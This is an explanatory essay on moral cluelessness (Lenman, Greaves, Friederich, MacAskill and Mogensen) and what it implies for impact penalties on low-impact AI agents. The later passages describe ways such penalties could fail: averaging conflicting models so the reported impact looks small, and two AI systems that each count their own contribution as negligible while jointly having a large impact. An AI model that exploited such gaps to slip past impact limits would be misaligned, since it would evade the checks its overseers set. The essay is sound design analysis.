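James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarize his argument. Acts usually have vast, untraceable consequences if they affect who comes to exist. Many important acts do this directly, and a very large number of trivial acts help to cause others that do. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that people have almost no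 idea which acts have the best consequences, so consequentialism cannot guide them.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts much of this for actual consequences. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she rejects the idea that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects will in fact cancel, because the sum of many independent effects tends to grow. If an act has $n$ unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average size of their sum is about

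$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

For 10,000 effects, the typical size of the sum is about 80 units. If the act also has a foreseeable benefit of one unit, the chance that it turns out better overall is only about 50.4 percent. With a million effects, the share of good ones would almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of one half, but the typical size of the sum would be about 800 units. The frequencies of good and bad effects can therefore be almost equal while the typical size of their sum grows with the number of effects.

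Greaves replies that decisions should depend on expected consequences. Helping an elderly woman across a road might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do so just as easily. If these two possibilities deserve equal credence, they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

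Greaves's reply depends on some form of the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects it because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle seems to give red a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower one when each colour is a separate option. Greaves answers that only the unrestricted principle fails. People rely on limited versions of it in everyday reasoning and in medical trials, even though nobody has stated the correct limits.

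For chaotic weather, the equality has a firmer basis than ignorance, because mixing makes the odds nearly equal starting from any smooth distribution, however one divides the possibilities. This argument does not cover every effect on who is born and what those people do, because their lives do not settle into a known physical measure.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, considers it too strict to require exactly equal odds, even in Greaves's own example. Helping the woman makes it more likely that five years later you will have befriended her or fallen in love with her son. Friederich would call cluelessness simple if there is no reason to expect either act's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better than the other's. This supports letting an AI agent change the odds slightly, but it also requires judging which consequences are better.

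Friederich explains most simple cases by the sensitivity of the causal link. The birth of a particular child depends on the help given to the woman, but it also depends on countless other details of that day's traffic, so he thinks it arbitrary to hold the helper responsible. His exception is a traveller at a fork who doesn't know which road leads to the harbour. The odds are equal, but the choice of road reliably determines whether he catches the boat. An agent that swaps unopened ballot boxes is in a similar position. In both cases the odds are equal only because someone lacks a fact that already settles the outcome, so equal odds are a weaker excuse here than in chaotic weather.

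### When the odds are unclear

Greaves thinks her reply fails for what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect one act to have much better unforeseeable consequences, reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, both because those children may have children and because lower child mortality changes how many children people choose to have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Greaves denies that such inconclusive arguments justify giving each side a probability of one half.

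The same mistake could make an agent's penalty misleadingly small. Suppose one credible model predicts that a bednet programme will raise the chance of a food shortage in 2060 by 3 percentage points, and another predicts that it will lower the chance by 3 points. An agent that gives both models equal weight will report no change. But both models predict a substantial effect and disagree only about its direction, which makes this case different from that of a displaced hurricane.

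Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in such a case should keep a set of probability functions instead of choosing one. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better according to every function in the set, while a restrictive rule permits it only if no alternative is better according to any of them. A low-impact agent could similarly go ahead if at least one credible model predicts a change within its tolerance, or only if all of them do. In the bednet example with a tolerance of 1 point, both rules would forbid the programme, whereas averaging the models would permit it. The stricter rule may often leave only the null action, whose impact is zero by definition.

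Friederich is more optimistic because causes that reliably push in one direction leave evidence. He reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell examined four ways bednets might do harm, including insecticide resistance in mosquitoes and damage to local markets, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. An agent could investigate an effect in the same way if similar cases exist, but a new technology may have no track record. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes, even in the simple cases.

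### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that unforeseeable effects are an even greater problem for people who reject consequentialism. Many such people hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than both the reasons against allowing harm and the reasons for providing equal benefits. On this view, an equal chance of helping strangers does not offset the chance of harming them.

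Their example is a sealed box containing two enchanted dice. You get a dollar for shaking the box, but doing so saves a life if the total is below the average and kills someone otherwise. They think the usual non-consequentialist view forbids shaking it. They argue that driving to the supermarket is very similar, because it slightly delays other drivers, which changes which children they conceive and so who causes accidents decades later. By their figures, an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in 1,000 accidents are fatal. About one motorist in 100 is involved in a fatal accident, so a trip that eventually replaced 100 future motorists with 100 others would on average cause about one such accident and prevent about one. If harms count for more than benefits, it seems that people should do as little as possible.

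For an AI agent, this would mean choosing the null action even if the odds were equal. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the principles behind it. They suggest that a non-consequentialist can best escape paralysis by devoting their life to improving the very long-term future. An agent that took this advice would deliberately try to shift the odds of distant events, whereas under the statistical reply it should leave those odds unchanged.

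They also consider a defence that is much like the statistical reply. Each person could accept an act in advance if it improves somebody's prospects and makes nobody's worse. A trip to the supermarket seems to pass this test, because it is as likely to help any given stranger as to harm them.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the defence with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. If every resident has the same chance of being a pedestrian and the same chance of being a patient, the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

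The example is a strong objection to an instruction that covers only each person's chance of survival. It is weaker against one that also covers causes of death, because the ambulance predictably raises the chance that an ambulance kills a pedestrian, while the trip to the supermarket does not predictably raise the chance of any kind of death. A reply in the forum discussion *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* similarly proposes that, when judging whether an act does harm, we should count it as causing an outcome only if it makes that outcome more likely. On this view, displacing a hurricane by accident is not doing harm, and the paralysis argument fails.

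Some acts seem wrong even though they leave the odds unchanged. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. If the trader refuses, the dictator will buy the same weapons from a competitor, so the chance that civilians die is the same. They think the trader should refuse. Unlike deaths from the hurricane, these are foreseeable, and the odds stay equal only because the competitor is ready to do the same harm.

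A penalty that compares the odds with those under the null action would permit the sale. Arbital describes a similar problem with two AI systems, each of which would take over the whole task if the other did nothing. Each system calculates that its own work makes almost no difference, so together they can have a very large impact while neither expects a significant penalty. Designers could have each system measure its impact as though the other did not exist, as the two agents that aim the laser at the asteroid do. To cover the arms trader as well, they would have to decide which human competitors the agent should leave out of its baseline.
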